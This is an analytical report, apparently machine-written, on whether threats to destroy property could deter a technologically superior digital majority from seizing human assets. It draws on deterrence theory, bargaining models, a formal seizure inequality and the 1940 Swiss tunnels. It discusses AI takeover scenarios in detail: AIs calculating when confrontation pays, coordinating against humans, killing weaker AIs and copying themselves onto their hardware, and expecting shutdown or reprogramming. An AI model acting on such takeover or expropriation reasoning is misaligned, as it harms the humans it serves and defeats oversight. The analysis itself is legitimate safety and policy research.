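# Whether threats to destroy property can deter a technologically superior seizer

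## What is being threatened, and against whom

In a destruction threat, the owner of some property threatens to destroy it if someone else seizes it. Retreating peoples have burned their own crops ahead of invaders since antiquity, and company boards use legal devices with a similar logic against hostile buyers. The idea now also comes up in the debate over whether advanced AI systems would trade with humans or take what humans own. In that case, the party to be stopped would have far better technology than the party making the threat.

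Suppose that humans still own most of the world's land, factories and data centres, but digital minds (minds that run on computers) do nearly all the work. The digital minds outnumber humans a thousand to one, build the robots and run the power grid. They could seize everything within a week, and no human army could stop them. The humans have laid explosives under the factories and data centres, and threaten to destroy them if anyone tries to take them. Should this threat change what the digital minds do?

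In this report, the owner is the party that holds the property and makes the threat, and the seizer is the party that could take the property by force. A digital majority is a population of digital minds that outnumbers biological humans and can act together. The analysis depends on what these minds can do, not on whether they are conscious. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), which studies conflict between humans and human-level AI systems, also defines those systems by what they can do.

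The definition's assumption of large numbers is easier to justify than its assumption of united action. Software can be copied quickly and exactly, and hardware can multiply as long as its output pays for its manufacture. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, infer that a digital population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. On united action, Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, point out that copying an AI whose goals make no reference to itself yields a population with identical motives. Guive Assadi (2026), in *The case for AI property rights*, doubts that AIs would be very united, since even fully rational parties hide information from one another and struggle to bind their future selves. The definition assumes the harder case of a united population,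 because a divided one would give humans other protections, such as playing rivals off against each other.

A digital majority could have a stronger motive to seize property than conquerors have today. Conquest is now mostly a bad investment because so much of a country's wealth lies in what its people can do. *AGI and War*, an online essay, gives the example of the United States occupying Mexico, which would wreck much of the value that Mexicans produce and lose the US a trading partner. Once machines do the work more cheaply, humans live off what they own, and "property is easy to steal". Bostrom and Shulman add that killing a human population destroys a country's production, whereas a conqueror who hacks or replaces a digital workforce and leaves the hardware intact gains that production. The seizer therefore wants working equipment, which a threat of destruction puts at risk. *Might law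 save us from uncaring AI* describes the seizer's apparent incentive to take property if its value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeds anything the human might produce with it.

Some writers expect law to restrain the seizer without any threat. Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, compares future humans to retirees choosing a country to live in, who have few skills to offer and so mainly need the locals to respect property. Assadi argues that AIs would have a selfish reason to respect it, because each would fear being the next victim once expropriation became normal. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* replies that AIs could keep such rules among themselves and leave humans out, much as humans never respected the property rights of dodos. A threat to destroy property is meant for the case where AIs do exclude humans in this way.

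### What else an owner could do

Owners can resist in other ways that are easily confused with threatening to destroy their property. They can hide it or move it out of reach, which works for gold and data but not for farmland. They can defend it with arms, hoping the seizure fails. An owner who threatens destruction instead accepts that the seizure would succeed and tries to deter it by reducing what the seizer would get. Owners can also sabotage the seizer's own property, but they have to reach it first, which a technologically superior seizer is well placed to prevent.

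Refusing to work is another, separate threat. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc that humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, the humans can either let the theft go or, at a loss to themselves, retake the zinc and punish the thief. The superintelligence gains most from unpunished theft, less from trade, and least from punished theft. It therefore buys the zinc if the humans would rather take the loss from punishing it than lose the zinc, and steals it otherwise.

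Thompson then gradually weakens the humans' position. When they can no longer impose sanctions, they can still flee to a rival superintelligence, so a ruler that takes too much loses future income. When there is no rival, a patient ruler still takes only part of what they produce, because taking more would leave less to take the next year. In the worst case for the humans, the superintelligence has no long-term stake in humanity. They then threaten to produce only enough for their own subsistence, so it has to pay for goods before they are made.

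Flight and refusal both protect a flow of future output, so they work only if the seizer wants what humans will make. A destruction threat protects a stock of existing assets, such as a mine or a working data centre. The owner needs to control the property only long enough to ruin it, and doesn't have to be capable of useful labour. If human work loses all its market value, Thompson's last source of leverage disappears, but a destruction threat may survive.

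### Denial and punishment

Deterrence theory, which developed around nuclear weapons during the Cold War, has a standard distinction between punishment and denial that applies here. Punishment works by harming things the attacker already has, while denial works by reducing what the attacker would gain. Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, compared the two in a 1959 monograph. According to Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, Snyder used denial to mean the ability to stop an enemy from gaining territory, and punishment to mean the threat of nuclear retaliation.

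According to *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (The American Interest, 2015), a threat of punishment deters only if the defender's weapons are known to be capable of reaching the attacker and getting past its defences, and if the pain would exceed whatever the attacker hoped to win. An owner with inferior technology will usually fail to meet these conditions. The owner can reach their own factory, however, without having to get past the seizer's defences.

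If an owner blows up a factory to keep it from a seizer, the seizer has spent resources on the attack and gained nothing, but everything it had before is untouched. The threat is therefore mainly one of denial. Yamashita, drawing on Snyder, describes denial as the kind of deterrence in which the defender is likely to act, the damage to the attacker is low and the attacker can estimate that damage easily. Punishment has the opposite features, and the defender may hesitate to carry it out because retaliation invites retaliation. Unlike an army that keeps the territory it denies an enemy, an owner who destroys the factory loses it too, and so also has a reason to hesitate. The threat therefore carries only the modest harm of denial, but is open to much of the same doubt as a threat of punishment. A threat is credible when the other side has reason to expect the threatener to carry it out, and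 a threat to destroy one's own property does not automatically meet that condition.

Snyder also held that no absolutely sharp line separates the two kinds of deterrence. Digital minds show why, because they run on computers. If part of the digital majority lives in the human-owned data centre from the opening case, destroying it could kill them, so the humans are threatening something the seizer already has. Placing explosives under an automated steel mill is purely denial, but placing them under an inhabited data centre is closer to holding hostages, which affects how the other side will react. The steel mill case matters most for owners who want only to keep their property.

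Snyder also distinguishes deterrence, which works on an enemy's intentions, from defence, which works on its capabilities. A retreating army that burns the grain in an invader's path is engaged in defence, because the invasion has already begun and the fire is meant to starve the invader. A threat to destroy property is meant to deter, and if it succeeds, nothing is destroyed. It succeeds when the seizer expects to lose more than it gains by attacking, a condition that deterrence theorists write as an inequality.

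### Why a stronger party might settle

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives the standard reason why even a seizer that is sure of winning might negotiate. Fighting is wasteful, so whatever division of the spoils a war would produce, both sides would do better to agree on that division beforehand and skip the war.

In Fearon's example, two parties must divide $100. They can agree on a split, or either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each party (half of $100, less $20), so neither should accept less than that. Any split that gives one party between $30 and $70, and the other the rest, leaves both better off than fighting. That range is $40 wide because the war would cost the two parties $40 in total.

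Let the whole stake be worth 1, let *p* be the probability that side A wins, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be each side's costs of war, measured on the same scale. If both sides are risk-neutral, A prefers any share above *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to fighting, and B prefers any deal that gives A less than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Fearon calls the interval between those two numbers the bargaining range. Its existence depends on three assumptions: there is some true probability of victory, neither side enjoys gambling on war, and the parties can divide the stake finely enough, using side payments if necessary.

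Now suppose the seizer is A, and it is certain to win a war that would cost it $1. It will refuse anything under $99. There is still a range of deals that both sides would prefer to war, but the owner is bargaining over the last dollar. Superior technology has hurt the owner by raising the seizer's chance of winning and cutting its cost of fighting. An owner who cannot change either number can still try to reduce what the $100 would be worth to the seizer after a win, by threatening to destroy the property.

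The parties may not reach a better deal even when one exists. Fearon finds two main reasons why rational parties fight anyway, and both apply here. The first is that parties have private information and a motive to misrepresent it. The owner has good reason to exaggerate how many charges are in place and how ready anyone is to set them off, and the seizer knows this. The second is that a party may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. A seizer that is growing stronger may leave the owner's share alone today and take it next year, so the owner has trouble trusting any settlement.

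Salib and Goldstein see a commitment problem at the centre of human–AI conflict. In their model the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. An agreement not to attack would not help, because the side that was attacked would be unable to sue. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, so that a long run of small, enforceable trades makes peace worth more than victory. Trade is a more attractive basis for peace than a threat to destroy property, because it creates wealth, while the threat can at best preserve it. But trade requires humans to have something worth buying, which Salib and Goldstein think could remain true for longer than many people expect.

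### Force and law

A digital majority might not need force to take human property, since votes, taxes and court orders can transfer as much as an army can, though more slowly. Shulman and Bostrom observe that ordinary democratic principles would entitle a vast supermajority of digital minds to political control, including over transfer payments and the system of property rights. Even a well-meant policy could strip humans of their wealth. If everyone receives the same basic income and the digital population keeps growing, the payment has to fall below what a human needs to live on.

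Assadi's example of legal taking is Alaska, which has roughly $1 trillion in wealth outside federal property. The other forty-nine states could pass a constitutional amendment withdrawing all rights from Alaskans, and they would easily win a civil war if Alaska resisted. Alaska has not had to rig its oil fields with explosives to deter them. Assadi thinks the other states hold back chiefly because total expropriation would destroy trust in property everywhere else.

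A threat to destroy property is poorly suited to deterring a majority that takes it gradually through taxes. Deterrence requires the other side to know what will trigger the response, and a rise in the property tax from 2% to 3% is a much less clear trigger than soldiers at the factory gate. Few people would believe an owner who threatened to destroy a steel mill over one percentage point, but an owner who accepts each small rise may have little left to protect after twenty of them. The owner also has more to lose by acting illegally. *Give AIs a stake in the future* argues that humanity's entire stake in an AI economy depends on the survival of the present system of laws, contracts and property rights. Owners who rig their assets for destruction to deter tax collectors undermine the system they rely on and give the majority a defensible reason to send in the police.

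Legal and forcible seizure overlap somewhat. Legal taking ultimately rests on force, and when officers arrive to occupy a plant whose owner has refused to hand it over, the situation is much the same as with an invading army. A government that confiscates a whole industry at once also wants it in working order, so a threat to destroy it might make the government hesitate. The threat does very little to deter gradual, lawful taking, so it is mainly useful against forcible seizure.

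Even there, whether the threat works depends on how much of the property's value the seizer would lose, and whether the seizer would care about the loss if it could build another steel mill within months. It also depends on whether the owner would be willing to destroy its own property, and whether it could do so in time against an opponent that may be able to disable the charges first.

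## When destroying the property removes the reason to take it

A seizer deciding whether to take a steel mill compares what it would have after taking it with what it would have if it left the owner alone. The deliberately simple model below, developed for this report, gives the amount of destruction the seizer must expect before it prefers to leave the mill alone.

### The condition

Let *V* be the value of the intact property to the seizer. *V* can't exceed the replacement cost, which is the cost, including delay, of getting the same use from other sources. A seizer that could build an equally good steel mill for 100 saves at most 100 by stealing one, however badly it needs steel. Let *K* be the cost of seizing the property, such as machines lost in the fighting. Let *B* be what the seizer gains by leaving the owner in place and would lose by attacking, such as future trade.

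Without a threat, seizure is worth *V* − *K* and restraint is worth *B*, so the seizer takes the property whenever *V* − *K* is greater than *B*.

Now suppose the owner wires the mill with explosives. The seizer may manage to disable them before anyone can use them. Call the chance of this pre-emption *p*, so that the explosives still work with probability 1 − *p*. Let *q* be the chance that an owner with working explosives sets them off, and *d* the share of the mill's value that the explosion destroys. The expected destruction is the product:

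*x* = (1 − *p*) · *q* · *d*

The seizer expects *V*(1 − *x*) to survive, and pays *K* whatever happens. Seizure therefore does not pay when

*V*(1 − *x*) − *K* ≤ *B*

Rearranging gives the amount of expected destruction that the owner needs:

*x* ≥ 1 − (*K* + *B*)/*V*

Only the sum of *K* and *B* matters, so a loss of trust after a seizure can count as a cost of seizing or as a benefit of restraint, but not both. *p*, *q* and *d* are the seizer's own estimates. Explosives therefore add to *x* only if the seizer believes in them, and they may add a lot even if they don't exist. The model also assumes that the seizer cares only about averages. A seizer that dislikes gambling would give up at a lower *x*.

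*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) uses a similar comparison for an AI deciding whether to fight human authorities. It defines the AI's incentive as the value of confrontation minus the value of peace. If the humans trust the AI, it cooperates when the incentive is negative and fights when the incentive is positive. At exactly zero, it might still attempt a takeover, since it gains nothing by waiting. An owner should therefore aim to make seizing the property worth clearly less to the seizer than leaving it alone.

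### A worked example

If *V* = 100, *K* = 5 and *B* = 10, a seizer facing no threat nets 95 by seizing the mill and 10 by holding back. A threat removes the advantage of seizing only if the seizer expects 15 or less of the mill's value to survive, so *x* must be at least 0.85.

Suppose the seizer has no hope of disabling the explosives (*p* = 0), thinks there is an 80% chance the owner will set them off, and expects the blast to ruin 90% of the mill. Then *x* is 0.72. The seizer expects 28 to survive and nets 23 after its costs, which is better than 10, so it attacks despite the threat.

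If the owner is certain to act and the blast would ruin 95% of the mill, *x* rises to 0.95. The seizer would spend 5 to salvage 5, so it prefers the 10 it gets from peace, and the threat works. If the seizer has an even chance of disabling the explosives first, *x* drops to 0.475 and seizure nets 47.5. The threat then fails by a wide margin, even though the owner is just as determined and the explosives are just as powerful. With these numbers, the threat deters seizure only if the chance of pre-emption is below about 10%.

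Small weaknesses compound because the factors multiply. If 1 − *p*, *q* and *d* are each 0.9, *x* is 0.73, and each would have to be about 0.95 for *x* to reach 0.85. Such high values are hard to reach when owners have their own reasons to back down and a technologically superior seizer has many ways to strike first.

If the mill is worth only 12 to the seizer, seizing it nets 7 even without a threat. That is less than 10, so the seizer leaves the mill alone and the explosives are unnecessary. The table varies the value of the property while holding *K* at 5 and *B* at 10.

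| Value to the seizer (*V*) | Net gain from seizing it intact | Expected destruction needed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 | none |
| 20 | 15 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 25 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 95 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 995 | 0.985 |

The threat is most useful in the middle rows, where the property is worth taking intact but a damaged remnant isn't worth fighting for. In the last row, the seizer attacks if it expects to save more than 1.5% of the value. A low *V* protects the owner only if *K* and *B* are not even lower. A seizer that can rebuild cheaply may put *V* at only 12, but if *K* and *B* are 0.5 each, the owner again needs an *x* of about 0.92.

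### Denial stops at zero

Suppose the seizer loses nothing by attacking and gains nothing from peace, so *K* and *B* are both zero. The threshold is then 1, so the owner has to convince the seizer that the explosion is certain and will destroy everything. Even then, the seizer would break even by attacking. If there is any chance that one furnace will survive, the attack is worth trying.

Denial can reduce the seizer's gain to zero but no lower, because the seizer keeps everything it had before. A threat of pure denial therefore deters only a seizer that has some cost of seizing or some gain from peace. This makes the threat weaker against a seizer with much better technology, which tends to push *K* towards zero.

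*B* can also be negative, if the seizer sees the owner as a danger and would be worse off leaving the owner in place. With *V* = 100, *K* = 5 and *B* = −10, the threshold is 1.05, which no amount of destruction can reach. This seizer would attack to remove the owner, even if it expected all the property to be destroyed.

Salib and Goldstein's description of AI systems under present law fits a negative *B*. An AI company owns its systems, and if a system's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company does better to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. A system that understands this expects peace to end in its own shutdown or reprogramming. Salib and Goldstein conclude that threatening further sanctions would add little deterrence, because such an AI already expects to lose everything. A threat to blow up a steel mill would add little for the same reason.

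### When the destruction spreads

The floor at zero disappears if the destruction also harms property that the seizer already has. Suppose humans own a power station that supplies the seizer's own factories. Let *H* be the loss to those factories if the owner blows up the power station, which happens with probability (1 − *p*) · *q*. Seizure then fails to pay when

*V*(1 − *x*) − *K* − (1 − *p*) · *q* · *H* ≤ *B*

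In the example where the owner was 80% likely to act, the seizer netted 23 from seizure and 10 from peace. An *H* of 16.25 would make these equal. If *K* and *B* were both zero, an *H* of 35 would be enough, whereas denial alone would have required destruction to be certain and total. The power station itself is worth no more to the seizer than it would cost to replace, but the damage to everything that depends on it can be much larger.

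Snyder called this kind of collateral harm punishment. It does little to deter pre-emption. In the case where the seizer had an even chance of disabling the explosives, *H* would have to be 75. A seizer whose factories depend on a rigged power station also has to worry about accidents and blackmail in peacetime. This lowers *B* and gives the seizer a reason to disarm the owner even if it has no use for the property.

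### What digital minds would lose by attacking

An owner who relies on denial therefore needs the digital majority to have something to lose by attacking. Humans might be able to make the attack itself harmful to the attacker. Guive Assadi briefly defends this idea in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, noting that insurgents who are sure to lose still inflict heavy losses on stronger opponents. Filan replies that AIs may be far better at security than today's armies. Assadi doesn't rest his case on human resistance, and it would be unwise to count on a large *K* against a seizer that can win within a week. The owner then has to rely on the gains from peace that the majority would lose by attacking.

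Rights for AIs are one way to create such gains. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving an AI inalienable ownership of its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and of the computing power it needs to exist. For an AI whose existence was already secure, a risky, energy-intensive takeover would be inefficient. In the model, ownership would raise *B* from negative to positive. Salib and Goldstein doubt that bare protections, such as a right not to be shut down arbitrarily, would achieve this. Humans cannot credibly promise to keep honouring such rights as AIs become more capable, and the rights are roughly zero-sum, since they make AIs better off only by making humans worse off.

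Salib and Goldstein instead favour trade, from which both sides gain. They imagine humans giving AIs computing power in return for a cure for a deadly cancer, followed by billions of smaller bargains. How much those bargains add to *B* depends on how patient the seizer is. If trade with humans is worth 1 a year to it forever, and it discounts the future at 10% a year, that stream is worth 10 today, as in the example. At 2%, the stream is worth 50, and the expected destruction needed to protect a mill worth 100 falls from 0.85 to 0.45. Patience doesn't raise *V* in the same way, because replacement cost still caps it.

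Only gains that the seizer would lose by attacking belong in *B*. Buying ore from a human mine does not count if the seizer could take the mine and dig the ore itself. The argument from trade therefore depends mostly on human work. Salib and Goldstein think humans may stay better than AIs at some valuable activities for a while, and that comparative advantage may keep them employed even after that. If an hour of AI labour is worth $1,000 in chip design, an AI loses money by spending that hour on an inspection job that a human would do for $20. This no longer holds once running an extra copy of the AI for an hour costs less than $20, because the copy can do the inspection while the original keeps designing chips.

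Assadi means his argument that each AI would fear being the next victim to hold even at that moment. He adds in *The case for AI property rights* that even if nobody touches an AI's own savings, they will buy less, because others stop working and investing when they expect to lose the proceeds. His main evidence is Soviet Russia's War Communism of 1918–1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned the peasants' crops. In the interview he says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%.

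Those figures can't show the effect of expropriation by itself, because Russia was in a civil war. The Bolsheviks were also taking property from people who grew the food and ran the factories. By contrast, if humans who live off rents in a digital economy lost everything, the economy would lose no labor.

In AXRP's interview, Filan objects that AIs could take property only from owners who do nothing useful. Assadi answers that any AI might one day become such an owner. He imagines an economy with AIs of low, medium and high ability. The least able AIs expect newer models to make them obsolete, after which they will live off their property just as the humans do. They therefore have a selfish reason to oppose a rule that lets others take the property of the unproductive.

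This argument depends on AI progress continuing long after human labour has lost its value, which Filan finds plausible. It has less force for AIs that never expect to become obsolete. Assadi suggests that even these AIs might fear a strike by weaker ones. Suppose the most able AIs do 60% of the work and weaker AIs do the other 40%. If the stronger AIs expropriate the humans, the weaker ones may conclude that they are next and refuse to work for the same wages. Filan points out that the stronger AIs could then kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the vacated hardware, which no human conqueror could do.

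Assadi suggests that weak AIs that saw expropriation coming might blow up the data centre they run in, and then "there's nothing to steal". He notes that breaking a computer is easier than making land permanently unusable, so in the model *d* is higher for data centres than for farms. Filan expects owners to protect computers better as they become more valuable, and neither thinks the question is settled. If such a threat worked, humans would benefit indirectly, since the strong AIs would have a reason to reassure the weak ones by leaving human property alone.

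*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* argues that theft from humans would not worry other AIs. The page is part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't decide the farmer is a thief and stop doing business with him. AIs would also have better grounds for trusting one another than a track record. They might inspect each other's minds for honesty, redesign themselves to be easier to read, or jointly build a third AI to represent both their interests. Humans could not take part in such deals, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

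The supplement also describes an imaginary city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, while humans do everything else. It is easy to predict that the mice will not stay in charge, though not when the arrangement will collapse. The comparison shows that formal ownership without power is fragile, but it doesn't cover owners who can negotiate or threaten to destroy their property, since mice can do neither. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AIs have no need to recognise human ownership if humans "are not much of a threat". A threat to destroy property is an attempt to change that condition, but if mutual inspection brought *B* close to zero, the threat would have to be nearly perfect.

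Assadi does not expect inspection to work that well. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so sharing weights might not prove much. One party could hide a back door in a jointly built AI, and weaker AIs might lack the skill to check it. But he accepts that AIs that had solved their coordination problems would have no reason to keep property rights, since property rights exist to solve such problems. His clearest historical example of total expropriation that made sense for the conquerors is the British colonisation of Tasmania, where the settlers found no authorities to negotiate with. He guesses that AIs are more likely to expropriate humans if a powerful, sharply separate society of AIs meets human society suddenly.

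A digital majority that can act together is close to the case in which Assadi expects his argument to fail. Owners facing such a majority should assume that digital minds' fear of having their own property taken next adds little to *B*. This fear would add more if digital minds differed widely in ability, expected to be overtaken, and could not verify each other's promises.

### The Swiss tunnels

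After France fell and Italy entered the war in June 1940, the Axis powers surrounded Switzerland almost completely. Italy depended on German coal, and because the British blockade had closed the sea route, much of that coal crossed Switzerland by rail through the Gotthard and Simplon tunnels. Farquet (2022), in *Neutral Switzerland, Summer 1940*, puts this traffic in 1941 at more than three times its 1939 level. By then it made up about half of Italy's coal imports.

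In the model, *V* is what the tunnels would have been worth in German hands, and *K* is the cost of invading a mountainous country. *B* was unusually large because Switzerland let the trains run, which already gave Germany most of the use of the tunnels. An invasion could add little to that and might close the route for months.

Two Swiss politicians proposed making that risk explicit, according to Tages-Anzeiger's *«In seiner ganzen Länge sprengen»* (2016). Karl Kobelt, who was about to join the government, suggested preparing to wreck the Gotthard line so thoroughly that repairs would take weeks or months. A few days later Gottlieb Duttweiler, the founder of the retailer Migros, urged the army's commander, General Henri Guisan, to mine the Gotthard tunnel along its entire 15 kilometres. Duttweiler calculated that the Gotthard carried about 26 coal trains a day and that the German-controlled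 Brenner route could handle only about a quarter as much. He meant the explosives as a threat, so he wanted word of them to leak out.

Guisan disagreed. He thought the Axis valued Switzerland as a transit country with intact railways, and that mining the tunnels would provoke it into threatening an invasion. In the model's terms, he feared that the threat would reduce *B*. Buying and placing the explosives would also have taken about two years and cost 59 million francs, and Britain refused to supply them. The Swiss dropped the project.

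Germans believed the threat anyway. Ernst von Weizsäcker, the state secretary at the German foreign ministry, wrote to his minister later in 1940 that Switzerland could not seriously resist an attack but would probably blow up both tunnels. According to Tages-Anzeiger, Duttweiler's idea had reached Berlin, and even Hitler. The letter is good evidence of what Weizsäcker believed but weak evidence that he got the idea from Duttweiler, since he had been Germany's envoy in Bern from 1933 to 1937 and could have worked it out for himself. Farquet dates the completion of the demolition scheme to 1942. For about two years, then, at least one senior German expected far more destruction than the Swiss could have carried out.

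Working explosives would not have guaranteed destruction either. In April 1945, the German army planned to blow up the Simplon Tunnel's southern portal, but Italian partisans and the Swiss secret service foiled the plan, according to the Swiss National Museum's *Showdown at the Simplon* (2020).

Historians disagree about how much the threat mattered. *The Swiss “War”*, a New Zealand newspaper article from September 1945, called the mined tunnels a formidable deterrent because an invader faced "the certain loss of the chief prize". According to the Swiss Federal Archives' *Memories of active service and réduit*, experts still differ on whether Germany ever intended to attack and why it did not.

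Farquet ranks the reasons Germany did not invade Switzerland and puts German strategy first. The terrain made Switzerland a poor route into France, and after France fell Germany turned its attention to Britain and then to the east. The German army drafted invasion plans between June and November 1940, but Farquet considers them mainly theoretical. He puts Italy second, because it preferred a buffer state to a longer border with Germany. The Alpine transit route comes third, though he calls it the "real asset" Switzerland held and faults the military historian Hans Senn for underrating it. He gives the Swiss army little weight. Most of the German plans assumed 9 to 11.5 divisions would be enough, and Switzerland was cutting its forces from about 450,000 men to 150,000 that summer.

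If Farquet is right, Switzerland may have resembled the mill worth only 12, which the seizer leaves alone with or without explosives. In that case, the tunnels show that a stronger power can take a destruction threat seriously, but not that the threat prevented an invasion. Coal transit and the threat to the tunnels also worked together, so their effects are hard to separate. Switzerland could threaten to destroy the tunnels if Germany invaded, but it could not safely close them to German traffic in peacetime. At the end of June 1940, Hans Richard Hemmen, Germany's chief negotiator in the trade talks, explicitly threatened war if the Swiss blocked the route.

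## What share of their wealth threateners can expect to keep

A threat too weak to prevent a seizure by itself can still save part of the property, because the seizer can demand a payment for leaving the rest alone. When the seizer expected to lose 72% of the steel mill worth 100, it still attacked, because attacking netted it 23 and staying away only 10. If the owner had offered it 15 to stay away, the seizer would have had 25 and accepted, and the owner would have kept 85.

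Any payment between 13 and 100 leaves both sides better off than a seizure would. The theory of taxation offers one way to narrow this very wide range. *Power and Taxes* (Aumann and Kurz, 1977) models a democracy in which any majority can take everything the minority owns. The minority can't prevent this, but it can destroy its property so that the majority gets nothing.

The model predicts a compromise in which people pay taxes and the revenue goes back to the population. The threats to expropriate and to destroy property determine the terms of this compromise, but neither is carried out. The marginal tax rate, the share of each extra unit of wealth that its owner gives up, is always at least 50%.

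### Why the compromise is about half

Kurz and Aumann find the compromise with a version of the Shapley value, a rule for dividing joint gains that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. When people join a group one at a time, the amount each person adds to what the group can secure can depend on the order in which they join. Each person's payoff is the average of the amount they add over all possible orders.

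Suppose three people own 6, 3 and 0 units of wealth. One person alone is a minority and can secure nothing, because the other two will take whatever that person doesn't destroy. Any two people are a majority and can keep what they own, but they get nothing from the third person, who destroys his or her own property first. All three together have 9.

In two of the six possible orders, the richest person joins first and adds nothing. When they join second, they form a majority with the person already there, so they get credit for everything the pair owns, which is 9 if the other person owns 3 and 6 if the other person owns nothing. In the two orders where they join last, they add their own 6. The average of 0, 0, 9, 6, 6 and 6 is 4.5. The same procedure gives 3 to the person who owns 3 and 1.5 to the person who owns nothing.

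A 50% tax would produce these payoffs if the government shared the revenue equally. The three people would pay 3, 1.5 and 0, and each would get 1.5 back. In *Distributive politics*, Osborne (2025) derives the same tax scheme for a whole society. He also derives it from a different rule, which picks the division that minimizes the dissatisfaction of the most dissatisfied group, so the result does not depend on the Shapley value.

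If nobody can destroy anything, any two of the three people control all 9 units. Whoever joins second then gets credit for 9, and since everyone joins second equally often, each gets 3. In *An Analysis of Power in Exchange Economies*, Osborne (1979) proves more generally that in one class of economies where a minority cannot prevent expropriation, the compromise gives everyone equal wealth.

Being outnumbered matters surprisingly little in this model. Suppose one human owns 1,001 units and 1,000 digital minds own nothing. The human pays half in tax, and everyone, including the human, receives 0.5 units from the proceeds. The human ends up with 501 units and each digital mind with 0.5. If the human can't destroy anything, everyone ends up with 1. The ability to ruin the property therefore accounts for 500 of the human's 501 units.

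Kurz and Aumann's companion paper, *Power and Taxes in a multi-commodity economy* (1977), shows that making the payment in steel is equivalent to making it in money when the population consists of very many individually insignificant people, but not when there are only a few people.

### The bargain between two sides

A digital majority that acts together would bargain as a single party. A few lines of arithmetic, which are not in Kurz and Aumann's paper, give the split between two parties. The arithmetic uses a rule by the mathematician John Nash, which *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) restates as a formula. Each side announces what it will do if talks fail. The two sides then choose whatever gives them the largest total and split the gain over failed talks equally.

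Let *e* be the owners' wealth and *m* the majority's own wealth. If talks fail, the owners destroy their property and have nothing, while the majority still has *m*. An agreement saves *e*, which the two sides split equally, so the owners keep *e*/2. The majority's own wealth doesn't affect this share, because the majority keeps *m* either way.

Now suppose the seizer expects to lose only a share *x* of the property if talks fail. It would then end up with *m* + (1 − *x*)*e*, so an agreement saves only *xe*, and the owners keep

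*xe*/2

An owner with perfect explosives keeps 50%. If the seizer has an even chance of disabling the explosives first, *x* is 0.475 in the steel mill example and the owner keeps about 24%. If *x* is 0.1, the owner keeps 5%. A weak threat therefore gains the owner something in a negotiation, even though it would not deter a seizer that refuses to negotiate. The same change to the many-person model gives a matching marginal tax rate of 1 − *x*/2 for people who are indifferent to risk.

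The owner also keeps more because an agreement spares the seizer the cost of attacking and preserves the benefits of peace. If attacking costs the seizer 5 and peace is worth 10 to it, the owner of the mill keeps (72 + 5 + 10)/2, or 43.5, and hands over 56.5.

Nash's rule is oddly pessimistic when the threat is strong. If *x* is 0.95, the seizer would rather leave the mill alone than attack it, so an owner who understood this could refuse to pay anything. The rule still has the owner hand over 45, because it lets both sides commit to threats they would rather not carry out, including the seizer's threat to attack at a loss.

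Kohlberg and Neyman emphasise this feature with an example. One player can accept 1 while its opponent gets 5, or reduce both payoffs to 0. Choosing 0 over 1 would be irrational, so a theory that ignores empty threats predicts 1 and 5. Nash's rule counts the threat and gives each player 3.

Owners can therefore keep more than half of their wealth when they alone can commit themselves, and less when only the seizer can. If neither can, the result depends on what each side would do after talks failed, and the owner's threat to use the explosives may be less credible than the seizer's threat.

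### Counter-threats

The majority can also threaten to harm the owners themselves. Let *h* be the harm that the owners should expect if talks fail, measured in the same units as their wealth. An agreement now saves *xe* of property and spares the owners *h* of harm, for a total gain of *xe* + *h*. The owners start from −*h* and receive half of the gain, which leaves them with

(*xe* − *h*)/2

If *e* is 100 and *x* is 0.72, the owners keep 36 when there is no counter-threat, 16 when *h* is 40, and nothing when *h* reaches 72. The formula turns negative above 72, but owners cannot hand over more than they have. The majority can reduce what the owners keep without improving its own position. Aumann, Kurz and Neyman (1987) explain in *Power and Public Goods* that a threat serves only to influence the final compromise, so making failure to agree worse for the other side helps as much as making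 it better for oneself.

The majority may itself lose something by carrying out a counter-threat. If it loses *c*, the owners keep (*xe* − *h* + *c*)/2. Kohlberg and Neyman show the same effect in an example where the first player's share falls from 3 to 2.5 when it can lose an extra 1 by carrying out the threat. But a technologically superior majority could probably do a lot of harm while losing little. If humans depend on it for food, electricity and medicine, *h* could easily exceed the value of everything they own.

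The effect of *h* seems to be the weakest point in the case for destruction threats. An owner who can ruin a factory has some leverage over a seizer that wants it, but the seizer may have far more because it can threaten the owner's life. The owner's best reply is that the seizer might not bother with revenge, since it wouldn't bring the factory back. But the owner's threat has the same weakness, since blowing up the factory wouldn't return it to the owner either.

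### Fear of losing everything

The even split also assumes that both sides are indifferent to risk. Kurz and Aumann measure attitudes to losing everything with what they call the fear of ruin, *u*(*w*)/*u*′(*w*). Here *u*(*w*) is the utility of wealth *w*, with *u*(0) = 0, and *u*′(*w*) is the extra utility from one more unit of wealth.

*Fear of Ruin* (Foncel and Treich, 2005) shows that multiplying this number by a small probability of ruin gives roughly what a person would pay to insure against that ruin. Someone indifferent to risk would give up 1% of their wealth to remove a 1% chance of losing all of it, while someone whose utility is the square root of wealth would give up about 2%.

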